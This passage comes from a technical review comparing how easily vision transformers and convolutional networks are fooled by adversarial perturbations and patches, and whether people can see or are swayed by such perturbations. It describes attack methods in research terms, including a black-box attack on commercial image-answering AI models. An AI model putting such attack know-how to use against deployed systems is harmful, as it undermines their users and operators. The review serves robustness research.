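| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 7.9 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7 | 42.4 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.6 | 28.2 | 13.2 |
| VGG-16 | 71.6 | 26.3 | 16.7 |

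ViT-B was much more accurate than the ResNet-50 under both PGD and AutoAttack. Swin, which also uses attention, was 12 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 under PGD but 5 points less accurate under AutoAttack, so the advantage doesn't extend to transformers in general. With perturbations of 2.6 grey levels, AutoAttack reduced every model's accuracy to almost zero.

Shao and colleagues also compared models without running an attack. Their method, denoised randomised smoothing, adds random noise to many copies of an image, cleans each copy with a second network and lets the classifier vote on the label. If the most common label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, then no perturbation with an L2 norm below

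R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.05, R is about 0.37, which is equivalent to shifting every pixel value by a quarter of a grey level. Because the vote only estimates the two probabilities, the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

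For perturbations with a norm of up to 0.5, the method guaranteed a correct label on 39.7% of images for ViT-S and 26.8% for ResNet-50. The denoising step might explain this gap, but a weak attack can't. On noisy images, ViT-S with its denoiser was 64.8% accurate and ResNet-50 with its own was 47.8%, so ViT-S was already 17 points ahead even without adversarial perturbations.

### Matching size and training

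Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* that such studies compared unlike models. ViT-B has about 86 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 25 million, and the two usually also differ in training data, training length and augmentation. Bai and colleagues instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, which has 22 million parameters, and trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The models were almost equally accurate on unperturbed images, at 76.9% and 76.8%.

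Under AutoAttack at a quarter of a grey level, DeiT-S kept 22.1% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. At four grey levels, both fell to zero. Bai and colleagues conclude that transformers are no more robust than CNNs, which goes slightly beyond these figures, because DeiT-S led by 4.3 points at a quarter of a grey level and the zero scores don't show which model is more robust. The two were equally robust only after adversarial training, once the ResNet used the transformer's activation function.

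The models in the AutoAttack test were also not fully matched, because DeiT-S was trained with three kinds of strong data augmentation and an optimiser suited to transformers, while ResNet-50 was trained with a plain recipe.

Even so, the lead was far smaller than in Shao and colleagues' tests, where a DeiT-S kept 43.1% accuracy at the same budget, 30 points more than ResNet-50. That DeiT-S had been trained partly to imitate a CNN, while Bai and colleagues' version was trained for 100 epochs instead of the usual 300 and without several of DeiT's regularisation methods. These training differences probably account for most of the gap between the two DeiT-S results, 43.1% and 22.1%, because sampling error on Shao and colleagues' 1,000 test images is only about three points.

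Shao and colleagues defend using publicly released models, each tuned by its own designers, arguing that a common training recipe may suit one architecture and leave the other below its best. Bai and colleagues' experience supports this concern, since ResNet-50's adversarial training collapsed when they used the transformer's optimiser.

Comparing each model at its best is more useful for choosing between released models. Testing whether attention itself makes a model robust requires training both architectures with the same recipe, and the result then holds only for that recipe.

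### What the data, the training and the attack contribute

Extra pre-training data seems to give little protection against faint perturbations. In Benz and colleagues' tests, PGD perturbations of 0.3 grey levels raised the error rate by 54.3 percentage points for a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and by 53.9 points for one trained on ImageNet alone. In Shao and colleagues' AutoAttack test, a ResNet-50 pre-trained on 940 million images kept an accuracy of only 8.1%, compared with 13.2% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

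The training method matters more than the architecture. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. A ViT-B trained this way on ImageNet alone kept 59.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, 20 points more than the ordinary ViT-B. That gain is about three-quarters as large as the 27-point gap between the ordinary ViT-B and ResNet-50.

Small design details can also affect robustness. Gu and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then attacked them by replacing one small square of each image with an adversarial pattern. With weight standardisation, which rescales a layer's weights, the attack fooled the network on 51.3% of images. Adding group normalisation, which rescales groups of channels, raised the rate to 71.1%, although accuracy on unperturbed images hardly changed. BiT, a ResNet that researchers often compare with ViTs,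 uses both techniques.

Training length is another factor. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, studied "delayed robustness", in which a network starts to resist small perturbations long after its test accuracy has levelled off. They observed it in ResNet-18 and small ViTs, and attribute it to a few very large values inside the network, which push images away from the boundaries between its linear regions.

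Setting the four largest of these values to zero in a small ViT reduced the share of predictions that an attack left unchanged from 39.8% to 21.9%. Zeroing four random values had almost no effect. Ordinary accuracy also fell when the largest values were zeroed, from 71.9% to 59.4%, so they contribute to more than robustness. If delayed robustness also occurs on ImageNet, two architectures trained for the same 100 epochs may have reached different stages of it.

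The choice of attack matters too, and not always in the same direction. FGSM overstated robustness more for ResNets in Bhojanapalli and colleagues' tests, but more for ViTs in those of Benz and colleagues. At half a grey level, switching from FGSM to PGD raised the error rate from 52.8% to 86.5% for ViT-B and from 77.6% to 97.9% for ResNet-50. Iterated attacks may also overstate the robustness of ViTs. Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, trace the problem to the softmax function in each attention block. If aᵢ is the attention weight of patch i and zⱼ the score of patch j before the softmax, then

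∂aᵢ/∂zᵢ = aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) and ∂aᵢ/∂zⱼ = −aᵢaⱼ for j ≠ i

When one attention weight is close to one and the rest are close to zero, the gradients of all the weights nearly vanish, and the computer may round very small values to zero. The gradients then give PGD and Carlini and Wagner's attack too little information about how to change the attention weights.

Unusable gradients probably don't explain ViT-B's lead in Shao and colleagues' tests. The lead grew from 21 to 27 points when they replaced PGD with AutoAttack, which includes a search that doesn't use gradients. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (2021) also used an attack designed for models with unusable gradients, to rule out this problem in the attention layers. According to Mondal and Jagtap, strong attacks in that study left both ViTs and CNNs with almost no robust accuracy.

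Architecture itself seems to have some effect. Under AutoAttack, Shao and colleagues' hybrid of a ResNet and a transformer kept only 27.7% accuracy, 12 points less than ViT-B, which was pre-trained on the same data. Convolutional layers at the input apparently reduce robustness, which fits their sensitivity to fine-grained perturbations.

### How one altered patch can dominate

Transformers often become easier to fool than convolutional networks when the attacker can change the pixels in one small square by any amount but can't change the rest of the image. Gu and colleagues trained their ResNets with exactly the same recipe as the transformer DeiT, a closer match than Bai and colleagues achieved. Changing a single 16 by 16 pixel square, 0.5% of the image, fooled DeiT-small about twice as often as ResNet-50. Changing two squares fooled DeiT-small 95.4% of the time and ResNet-50 59.3% of the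 time.

Common corruptions, such as noise and blur, had the opposite effect. When Gu and colleagues applied them to 96 of the 196 patches in each image, DeiT-small misclassified 7.4% of the images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%.

Attention can explain both results. Suppose one query gives all 197 vectors in a ViT a score of 0, so each receives a weight of about 0.5%. If an attacker raises one patch's score to 5, its weight becomes

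e⁵ / (e⁵ + 196) ≈ 43%

At a score of 10, the attacked patch gets 99% of the weight, so the updated vector comes almost entirely from that patch's content. An attacked patch that matches the query poorly gets a low score and contributes little. A convolutional filter's weights are fixed, so an attacked patch can't change them.

Gu and colleagues tested the explanation by dividing the scores by a temperature greater than 1 before the softmax. With a temperature of 2, a score of 10 counts as 5, and the weight in the example drops from 99% to 43%. The change made DeiT more robust to adversarial squares and had little effect on its ordinary accuracy.

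Results from other architectures also suggest that attention makes transformers easier to fool with a square. A square fooled an MLP-Mixer, which has patches but no attention, on 31.4% of images, about the same rate as ResNet-50. Swin was about as robust as the CNNs, perhaps because each patch can directly influence only other patches in its local window.

In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) explain how one patch can capture attention from nearly all the others. The queries in an attention head can form one cluster and the keys another, some distance away. If an attacker moves a single key towards the queries, that key's score rises for almost all of them.

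Ordinary attacks make little use of this weakness. An attention layer multiplies weights by values, so its gradient has one part for the weights and another for the values. In the ViTs that Lovisotto and colleagues examined, the part for the weights was typically about 20 times smaller, so PGD worked mainly through the values. Their attack, Attention-Fool, also maximises the patch's scores before the softmax, where the gradient hasn't shrunk.

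The square was placed in the top left corner. ViT-B kept 13.5% robust accuracy under PGD, 3.1% under PGD with momentum, and 0.1% under PGD with both momentum and the attention term. ResNet-50 kept 49.0% under PGD with momentum. But the corner position favours the ResNet, which is most vulnerable near the centre of the image.

### Why the patch grid matters

A square that exactly covers one patch lets the attacker set all 768 values that go into that patch's vector. If the square is centred on a corner where four patches meet, the attacker sets only 192 of the 768 values for each of the four patches, and so has less control over any single key.

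When Gu and colleagues placed the square at random instead of aligning it with the grid, its success rate on DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still well above the 30.6% for ResNet-50. Alignment therefore explains only part of the transformer's weakness in this test.

### Patch-Fool and the strength of the change

Fu and colleagues used variants of Patch-Fool to find out when ViTs become more vulnerable than CNNs. The table gives robust accuracy, in per cent, against attacks that change a single patch and shift each pixel value by no more than a set number of grey levels.

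| Limit | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| 32 | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| 128 | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| None | 6.3 | 24.0 |

DeiT-S was more robust to weak changes and less robust to strong ones. Which model was more robust also depended on how the changed pixels were arranged. When the attack altered 0.5% of the pixels, all within one patch, DeiT-S kept 7.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 24.0%. When the same number of pixels could come from anywhere in the image, DeiT-S kept 3.6% and ResNet-50 kept 0.2%.

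Fu and colleagues designed Patch-Fool to mislead attention, but the attention term in its loss contributed little. DeiT-B's accuracy under attack was 22.1% without the term and 19.0% with it. Most of the drop in accuracy came from letting the attacker choose the content of a whole patch freely.

The results for weak changes may also depend on training. With changes limited to eight grey levels, Fu and colleagues' attack left DeiT-tiny with 57.6% accuracy and ResNet-18 with 45.3%. Gu and colleagues used the same limit but found DeiT-tiny easier to fool, with a fooling rate of 11.2% compared with 2.9% for ResNet-18. Fu and colleagues used the official pre-trained ResNets, whereas Gu and colleagues used ResNets trained with DeiT's recipe. The two attacks also used different methods to choose the patch.

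Bai and colleagues showed that training can have a large effect on robustness. They used an attack that pastes four textured squares over at most 10% of the image. The transformer, DeiT-S, kept 47.7% robust accuracy, while the plain ResNet-50 kept only 19.7%. When they trained ResNet-50 with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, its robust accuracy rose to 49.1%, slightly above the transformer's. Adding RandAugment, which applies random distortions, raised it to 52.4%.

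### Off-grid patches and a better search

Croce and Hein showed that earlier tests had overestimated the robustness of both architectures. Their attack first spends 20 steps on a square at each of 196 positions aligned with the grid and 169 positions centred on the corners of its cells. It then spends 480 more steps on the most promising fifth of each type of position. The attack maximises the margin by which the highest score for a wrong class exceeds the score for the correct class, rather than maximising cross-entropy.

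DeiT-S kept 0.0% robust accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 1.2%. Patch-Fool had left them with about 6% and 24%, though on different test images. The ResNet's apparent advantage shrank from about 18 points to 1.2. The transformer XCiT-S was the most robust of the three, at 4.1%. Off-grid squares worked slightly better against it than grid-aligned ones, so testing only aligned squares can overstate a transformer's robustness.

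These results are compatible with those of Gu and colleagues, who measured how often a square succeeds at a specified position. Croce and Hein counted an image as lost if a square at any position succeeded. If a square had an independent 30.6% chance of fooling ResNet-50 at each position, trying ten positions would fool it on 97% of images. Real positions aren't independent, but the example shows how a model can be fairly robust at a typical position and barely robust at all when the attacker can choose the position.

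Croce and Hein also attacked DeiT-B with the square fixed in the top left corner. Lovisotto and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 13.1% in this setting. Croce and Hein's attack reduced it to zero without an attention term, so an attacker evidently doesn't need one if the search is good enough.

### The position in 2026

In their 2026 review, Mondal and Jagtap conclude that ViTs are as vulnerable as CNNs to adversarial attacks but fail in different ways. For models with standard training, the evidence supports this at perturbation budgets of about one grey level or more, and for squares placed where they do the most damage. At smaller budgets, the original ViTs are usually somewhat harder to fool, and how much harder depends heavily on training.

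The review cites Bai and colleagues' finding that CNNs can match ViTs under PGD as a general result, but that finding comes from adversarially trained models. The review also attributes robust accuracies of 59.8% for ViTs and 16.7% for CNNs to adversarial training. In Shao and colleagues' tables, those figures are for the ViT-B with sharpness-aware minimisation and VGG-16, neither of which was adversarially trained.

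*Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites studies that found no inherent advantage for transformers. It notes that most of this research measures performance without analysing what attention contributes during adversarial training.

Models with the same architecture can differ greatly in how easily they are fooled. In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) took four ViT-B/16 models that had been pre-trained differently and fine-tuned them to recognise whether an image shows a person. They then computed a large, realistic-looking patch against each model. The patches made the most robust model miss the person in 40.0% of images and the least robust in 99.97%. The number of steps used to compute the patches also varied, so pre-training may not be the only cause of the difference.

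*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) still ranks transformers higher, using a method called I-ASIDE that scores how much a model relies on robust features. ViT-B, Swin-B and another transformer, MaxViT, scored above the CNNs, and parameter count did not predict the score. But EfficientNet, a CNN, can perform comparably on robustness benchmarks, according to the paper. A high score also does not guarantee high robust accuracy, since Swin-S, a smaller version of Swin-B, did worse than ResNet-50 under AutoAttack.

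## Can people see the perturbations?

White-box attacks with a budget of one grey level fool standard CNNs and ViTs on nearly every image. People usually miss a change that small in a photograph. At eight grey levels, a common budget in robustness research, reported detection rates range from about 25% to over 80%. The rate depends on the task, the photographs and the attack, all of which differ between studies.

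### Measuring detection

In a yes/no test, an observer sees one image at a time and says whether someone has altered it. The share of perturbed images that the observer flags is the hit rate. It means little without the false-alarm rate, which is the share of unperturbed images that the observer flags by mistake. A person who flags 60% of both kinds has detected nothing. Signal detection theory, the standard way to analyse such tests, combines the two rates into a sensitivity score:

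d′ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false-alarm rate)

As before, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. A d′ of 0 means the observer performs at chance. An observer who flags few images can have the same d′ as one who flags many.

In a paired-choice test, the observer sees an original image and its perturbed copy and must pick the altered one. Guessing gives 50% accuracy, and a reluctance to report changes doesn't affect the score because everyone must choose. In a variant used in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (2022), people had up to 10 seconds to say whether two images were completely identical. The researchers had computed the perturbations for sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain, rather than for a classifier. People detected perturbations of strength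 1 on the study's scale with 51% accuracy after correction for bias, where chance was 50%.

People seem to notice perturbations more easily when they can compare the altered image with the original. In *Hide and Seek* (2022), which covers many kinds of attack, observers called 75.9% of side-by-side pairs different, but flagged 62.2% of altered images as unnatural or malicious when they judged them alone. For attacks that add noise, the rates were 62.0% and 49.4%. These are hit rates, so part of the drop could be because observers were more reluctant to flag an image when they saw it alone.

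In all the studies described here, people knew to look for alterations. Someone sorting photographs for another purpose would probably notice fewer of them, although practice at the task might raise detection rates.

### Detection at different budgets

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) surveyed 330 people online. Each person first saw an unperturbed image and one perturbed by eight grey levels, then a second pair with a change of only one level, to show how hard the task could be. They then judged 50 bird images, each 224 pixels wide, made up of 10 original photographs and four copies of each, perturbed by up to 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. The perturbations were always generated using a CNN, either a ResNet-50 or a DenseNet-121.

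People flagged over 80% of the images perturbed at eight grey levels and more than half at four. They did poorly at one and two levels, and Redgrave and Czajka say people almost always missed minimally perturbed images. The paper gives the exact rates only in a graph, including the false-alarm rate for the originals. Four in five images contained a perturbation, so people who expected about half may have held back from flagging more. Everyone also saw five versions of each photograph, and comparing them from memory may have made the task easier than judging a single picture.

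On the same collection of birds, AutoAttack needed only one grey level to cut a standard ResNet-50's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%.

Two earlier studies used coarser measures. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared 31 perturbed images with their originals and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating was below 2 for budgets of one to eight grey levels and above 2.5 for 16 and 32. The average can be below 2 even when most people see the change. If 60% see a difference that doesn't annoy them (a rating of 2) and the rest see none (a rating of 1), the average is 1.6.

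In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021), groups of 11 online workers voted on whether someone had digitally altered a photograph of a face. For one attack, the majority vote was correct on 47% of images at the two smallest perturbation budgets, then on 56%, 64% and 61% as the budget grew. Workers could also answer that they couldn't tell, so 47% is not necessarily worse than guessing. With 100 images, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the drop from 64% to 61% is probably noise.

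### Perturbations made with ViTs

In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) attacked commercial AI models that answer questions about images. Their method, M-Attack-V2, computes perturbations on several ViTs from CLIP, a family of models trained to match pictures with captions. Observers labelled 25 perturbed and 25 unperturbed images as "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over 10 groups of users, but Zhao and colleagues do not report the size of each group.

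At 16 grey levels, observers flagged 42% of the perturbed images and 2% of the unperturbed ones. At eight, they flagged 27.4% and 6.9%. Zhao and colleagues stress that 58% of the perturbed images passed at the larger budget. But a false-alarm rate of 2% suggests that people flagged an image only when they were nearly certain. The rates give a d′ of about 1.9 at 16 grey levels and 0.9 at eight. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, accuracy in a paired choice would be

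Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a probability. This gives about 90% at 16 grey levels and 73% at eight. These estimates are rough because they come from group averages. If the false-alarm rate at 16 grey levels were 5% instead of 2%, the 90% would fall to 85%.

At eight grey levels, people flagged 27.4% of M-Attack-V2's ViT-made perturbations but over 80% of Redgrave and Czajka's CNN-made ones. This doesn't show that ViT-made perturbations are harder to see, because the photographs differed and Redgrave and Czajka's observers saw several versions of each one. M-Attack-V2 also averages gradients over many random crops of the image, which smooths the spiky, patch-by-patch gradients of a ViT. Perturbations from a plain attack on a ViT might be easier to see.

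Zhao and colleagues also compared four attacks at the same budget of 16 grey levels. They showed ten people 40 perturbed images, ten from each attack, falsely told them that exactly half were perturbed, and asked them to select the 20 most perturbed. The table gives the share of each attack's images that people selected and the average change in pixel value, converted from the paper's L1 figures.

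| Attack | Selected (%) | Average change (grey levels) |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84 | 14 |
| SSA-CWA | 54 | 15 |
| M-Attack | 30 | 8 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32 | 10 |

Everyone had to select half of the images, so the four rates must average 50%. The rates can therefore be used to rank the attacks, but not to tell how often people would detect each one. The two attacks with the smallest average change were the least conspicuous, even though all four had the same limit. But people selected AnyAttack's images far more often than SSA-CWA's, which had a slightly larger average change, so the pattern of the perturbation must matter as well. Ten people are too few to measure its effect precisely.

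### Why the budget is a poor guide

An attack that doesn't limit how much each pixel changes can be harder to see than one that does. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, set no such limit and altered a single square of 84 by 84 pixels, 14% of the image. Their attack searches for a place where the classifier is vulnerable and the photograph has plenty of texture. It then penalises changes in smooth areas and is designed to preserve each pixel's base colour.

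Dutta and Zhang showed 20 pairs of images to 28 people with a background in machine learning. They identified the altered image in 4.2% of the pairs made with the new attack. They identified the altered image in 94.5% of the pairs in which ordinary PGD had changed the square by up to 16 grey levels. The 4.2% can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing, because people could also answer that both images looked clean. If they had been forced to choose, they might have done better than chance.

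Texture hides perturbations because existing detail makes added detail of a similar scale harder to see, an effect called masking. *Hide and Seek* reports high detection rates for most attacks on images with a simple foreground and a clean background. Zhou and colleagues use masking in their attack on ViTs by concentrating the perturbation on patches whose pixel values vary most. They judged visibility from the L2 norm, image-quality measures and example pictures, without testing people.

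### SCOOTER and the link with transfer

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) sets out a standard procedure for testing whether people can see an attack. The researchers applied it to six unrestricted attacks, which recolour an image or redraw parts of it with an image generator, without a fixed limit on how much the pixels change. After checks for colour blindness, comprehension and attention, 346 people rated images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).

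To count as imperceptible, an attack had to pass an equivalence test, which requires showing that any difference is smaller than a margin set in advance, here 0.2 rating points. An ordinary significance test may find no difference simply because the sample is too small. The same caution applies to the 51% accuracy in the same-or-different test. That result is close to chance, which suggests that people couldn't see the change, but establishing this would require a margin and a large enough sample.

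None of the six attacks passed. Images from AdvPP, the least visible attack, had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.59 for real photographs. Images from NCF, the most visible, averaged −1.69, compared with 1.03 for real photographs. The attacks targeted a ResNet-50 with adversarial training. This training forces attacks to make larger changes, so the same methods might be less visible against a standard model.

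People who saw AdvPP's images also trusted real photographs less, scoring them 0.59, while most other groups scored them about 0.9 to 1.0. In Zhao and colleagues' study, false alarms rose from 2% to 6.9% when the perturbations became fainter. Subtle alterations seem to make people suspicious of unaltered images too, so each comparison needs its own unperturbed images, judged by the same people.

Fazlija and colleagues then tested whether images that look more real also transfer better or worse. For each altered image, they counted how many of four other models (a standard ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, DeiT-B and Swin-L) it fooled. Within each attack, the rank correlation between this count and the human rating of how real the image looked was close to zero, ranging from −0.16 to 0.08.

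This applies to different images from the same unrestricted attack. For perturbations with a pixel budget, a larger budget should increase both transfer and visibility.

### Image-quality measures

Many attack papers report image-quality measures instead of testing whether people can see the perturbations. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows of two images, and equals 1 when the images are identical. LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and measures the distance between the internal features it computes for each, so 0 means no difference. Both measures capture more than the size of a perturbation, but they are substitutes for human judgement.

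Fazlija and colleagues compared 15 such measures, including SSIM and LPIPS, with their human ratings. TOPIQ, another measure based on a neural network, was the most consistent, but its rank correlation with the ratings was near zero for three of the six attacks. It rarely exceeded 0.3, and its highest value was 0.46, for one attack. None of the 15 tracked human judgement across all the attacks. The measures might do better on faint noise than on recoloured or redrawn images, but this study can't show that.

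A measure may also favour one architecture. With PGD confined to a square and limited to 16 grey levels, Dutta and Zhang report LPIPS values of 0.24 for ResNet-50 and 0.32 for VGG-16, but only 0.19 and 0.20 for two Swin transformers. By this measure, the transformers' perturbations are less visible, but SSIM is similar for all four models, between 0.79 and 0.81. On photographs of faces, most of the LPIPS gap disappears.

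LPIPS usually relies on a CNN, and perturbations transfer well between CNNs. A perturbation made for ResNet-50 may therefore disturb the network inside LPIPS more than it disturbs human vision, so the difference in LPIPS is weak evidence about what people would see.

### Spatial frequency and viewing distance

How fine a pattern looks depends on how large the image appears to the viewer. An image 15 cm wide, seen from 60 cm away, spans about 14.2 degrees of vision. If it is 224 pixels wide, one degree covers 224 / 14.2 ≈ 15.8 pixels. We can then convert two simple patterns into cycles per degree:

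- repeating every 16 pixels, like the patch grid of a ViT: 15.8 / 16 ≈ 1 cycle per degree
- alternating with every pixel, and so repeating every two: 15.8 / 2 ≈ 7.9 cycles per degree

The human contrast sensitivity curve describes how faint a pattern people can see at each frequency. On a bright screen, sensitivity typically peaks at around 2 to 5 cycles per degree and falls off on both sides. The finest pattern people with good eyesight can see has about 50 or 60 cycles per degree. At this distance, even pixel-by-pixel noise is much coarser than this limit. The two patterns lie on either side of the peak, and people should see both fairly well.

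The patch grid repeats once per degree, but it may be easier to see than a smooth wave at that frequency, because a pattern with a sharp edge at every patch border also contains finer waves. For example, if brightness rises steadily across each patch and drops at the border, the pattern has additional waves at 2, 3 and 4 cycles per degree, with a half, a third and a quarter of the main wave's strength. Human vision is most sensitive at these frequencies.

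The labels "high" and "low" can mislead here, because the high-frequency perturbations that fool CNNs include the frequencies to which people are most sensitive. Shao and colleagues' low band ends at 16 cycles per image, or about 1.1 cycles per degree at this viewing distance, and the high-frequency perturbations extend from there to about 8 cycles per degree.

A change of even one grey level can be visible on a plain background. Suppose stripes alternate one level above and below a mid-grey of 128. On a typical screen, brightness rises roughly as the pixel value to the power of 2.2, so the contrast is about 2.2 × 1/128, or 1.7%. People can see contrasts below 1% when the stripes are close to the width they see best. They nevertheless miss one-level perturbations in photographs of birds, probably partly because the feathers and foliage mask them.

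Which pattern is more visible could depend on viewing distance. From 120 cm, the frequencies double to about 2 and 16 cycles per degree, which brings the grid closer to peak sensitivity and makes the pixel-level pattern harder to see. From 30 cm, they halve to about 0.5 and 4, which makes the pixel-level pattern easier to see relative to the grid. Online surveys can't control viewing distance well, and Fazlija and colleagues list viewing conditions among the limits of their study.

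### CNN-made and ViT-made perturbations

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether people detect CNN-made or ViT-made perturbations more easily at equal size, so these predictions are tentative and based on what is known about the patterns. ViT perturbations contain more coarse structure, and some have visible edges along the patch borders. These edges form a regular grid, which should stand out against a clear sky or a plain wall and remain visible from further away. CNN perturbations contain more fine, irregular detail. People can see it at ordinary distances, but they may mistake it for film grain or poor image compression and not report it as tampering. Heavily textured parts of a photograph could mask either kind.

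"Equal size" would also need a careful definition for the perturbations, because the four attacks that Zhao and colleagues compared had the same budget but differed in average change. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that fools each model would be unsuitable, since ViTs usually need a larger one than CNNs and the sizes would not be equal.

*Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) perturbed each of 80 photographs with two attack methods and studied how 35 people perceived the results. This design could be adapted to compare architectures by using one method, plain PGD, on a CNN and a ViT, and matching the perturbations in both norms. Observers would make paired choices at two fixed viewing distances, which would also show whether the ranking reverses at the greater distance.

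## Do perturbations change what people judge an image to show?

The object in a clear photograph almost completely determines what people say they see. A faint perturbation towards "cat" may add a little evidence for a cat, but someone looking at a vase will still answer "vase". To measure any influence of the perturbation, experimenters have to weaken the influence of the object. They have shown pictures for a fraction of a second, left the correct answer off the list of choices, or asked people to compare two perturbed copies of one photograph.

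### Brief, masked images

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people on three pairs of classes: cat and dog, spider and snake, and broccoli and cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Ten high-contrast random patterns followed it to cut short further visual processing, and the person pressed one of two buttons. People make some mistakes under these conditions even with unaltered pictures, so small changes in accuracy can be measured. Brief viewing also leaves little time for feedback between visual areas of the brain, and the CNNs in the study have no equivalent of this feedback.

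The perturbations came from an attack on ten CNNs at once, with a budget of 32 grey levels, large enough for people to notice. A layer in front of each network blurred the outer parts of the picture, much as the eye does away from the centre of gaze. People saw four kinds of picture:

- an unperturbed photograph
- a photograph perturbed towards the other class in the pair
- a photograph with the same perturbation turned upside down
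- a photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, perturbed by 40 grey levels towards one of the two classes

The upside-down perturbation is a control for noise. It has the same size and nearly the same statistics as the original perturbation, but it no longer lines up with the photograph. It changed the predictions of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images, while the upright perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89%. If perturbations only made pictures harder to see, both versions should impair people's judgments about equally.

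People made more errors with the upright perturbation than with the upside-down one. Most participants were tested on more than one pair of classes, which gave 91 sets of results. Elsayed and colleagues report that accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of them. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) present the same data as Experiment 1 of *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They put the increase in errors at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval), or 0.66 standard deviations (Cohen's d).

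The aeroplane pictures give better evidence that the perturbation's direction matters. Both available answers were wrong, so people insensitive to the perturbation would have chosen the targeted class half the time. Participants chose it significantly more often than that for all three pairs. A perturbation that merely degraded the aeroplane could not make people favour "dog" when the attack targeted dog and "cat" when it targeted cat.

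Allowing changes of up to 32 grey levels is still a weakness, because the perturbation may cover details that distinguish a cat from a dog, while the upside-down version would cover other parts of the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the upside-down one, so they accept that covered details may explain part of the original effect.

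### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, also gave people unlimited time, but asked them to guess the label a machine had given each image. The main set was 48 abstract patterns that an evolutionary algorithm had produced to make AlexNet classify them as objects such as "bagel" or "pinwheel". Most of the images in the study were not perturbed photographs.

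When participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random one from the same set, they picked AlexNet's on 74% of trials. When they saw all 48 labels, 88% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. The results were similar when Zhou and Firestone replaced the guessing instruction with the question "What is this?"

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, object that counting participants in this way hides how weak the agreement was. A person guessing among 48 labels matches the network about once in 48 trials, so anyone with two or more matches counted as agreeing, as did half of those with exactly one. They calculate that even blindfolded participants would show 45% agreement by this method, so they instead measured the average share of images on which people chose the network's label.

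| Images | Choices | Mean agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns, random alternative | 2 | 74.2 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns, network's second choice as alternative | 2 | 61.6 | 50 |
| Abstract patterns, all labels | 48 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29.0 | 12.5 |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a noisy patch in one corner | 2 | 73.5 | 50 |
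| Textured 3D objects | 2 | 59.6 | 50 |

All these figures are above chance, but a minority of images accounted for much of the agreement. With 48 labels to choose from, people did no better than chance on 21 of the 48 patterns. In their appendix, Dujmović and colleagues identify only one pattern for which most people chose the network's label, "chain-link fence", and it does look like one.

Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In one, they replaced the randomly chosen alternative labels with ones that shared an obvious feature with the pattern. For an orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, the other choices were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement with the network fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. People had apparently been using colour and rough shape to rule out implausible labels. In another experiment, they used a gradient attack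 to turn random noise into images that AlexNet or ResNet-18 classified with over 99% confidence. People matched these images to the intended classes no better than chance.

They also tested 20 patterns to which at least nine out of ten CNNs had given the same label. People agreed with the networks more often than chance when the alternative labels were random, and less often than chance when the alternatives were similar. The below-chance result is partly due to the design, because the researchers chose the alternatives after asking 20 other people what the patterns looked like, so the network's label was competing with people's first impressions.

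These results are good evidence against the view that people and CNNs recognise such patterns in the same way. They have less bearing on perturbed photographs. Dujmović and colleagues accept that the effect with briefly shown images is real, though small. Zhou and Firestone doubted that their findings would extend to faint perturbations. They did not expect anyone to see a gibbon in the perturbed panda, even if forced to choose.

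### How to make perturbations that might affect people

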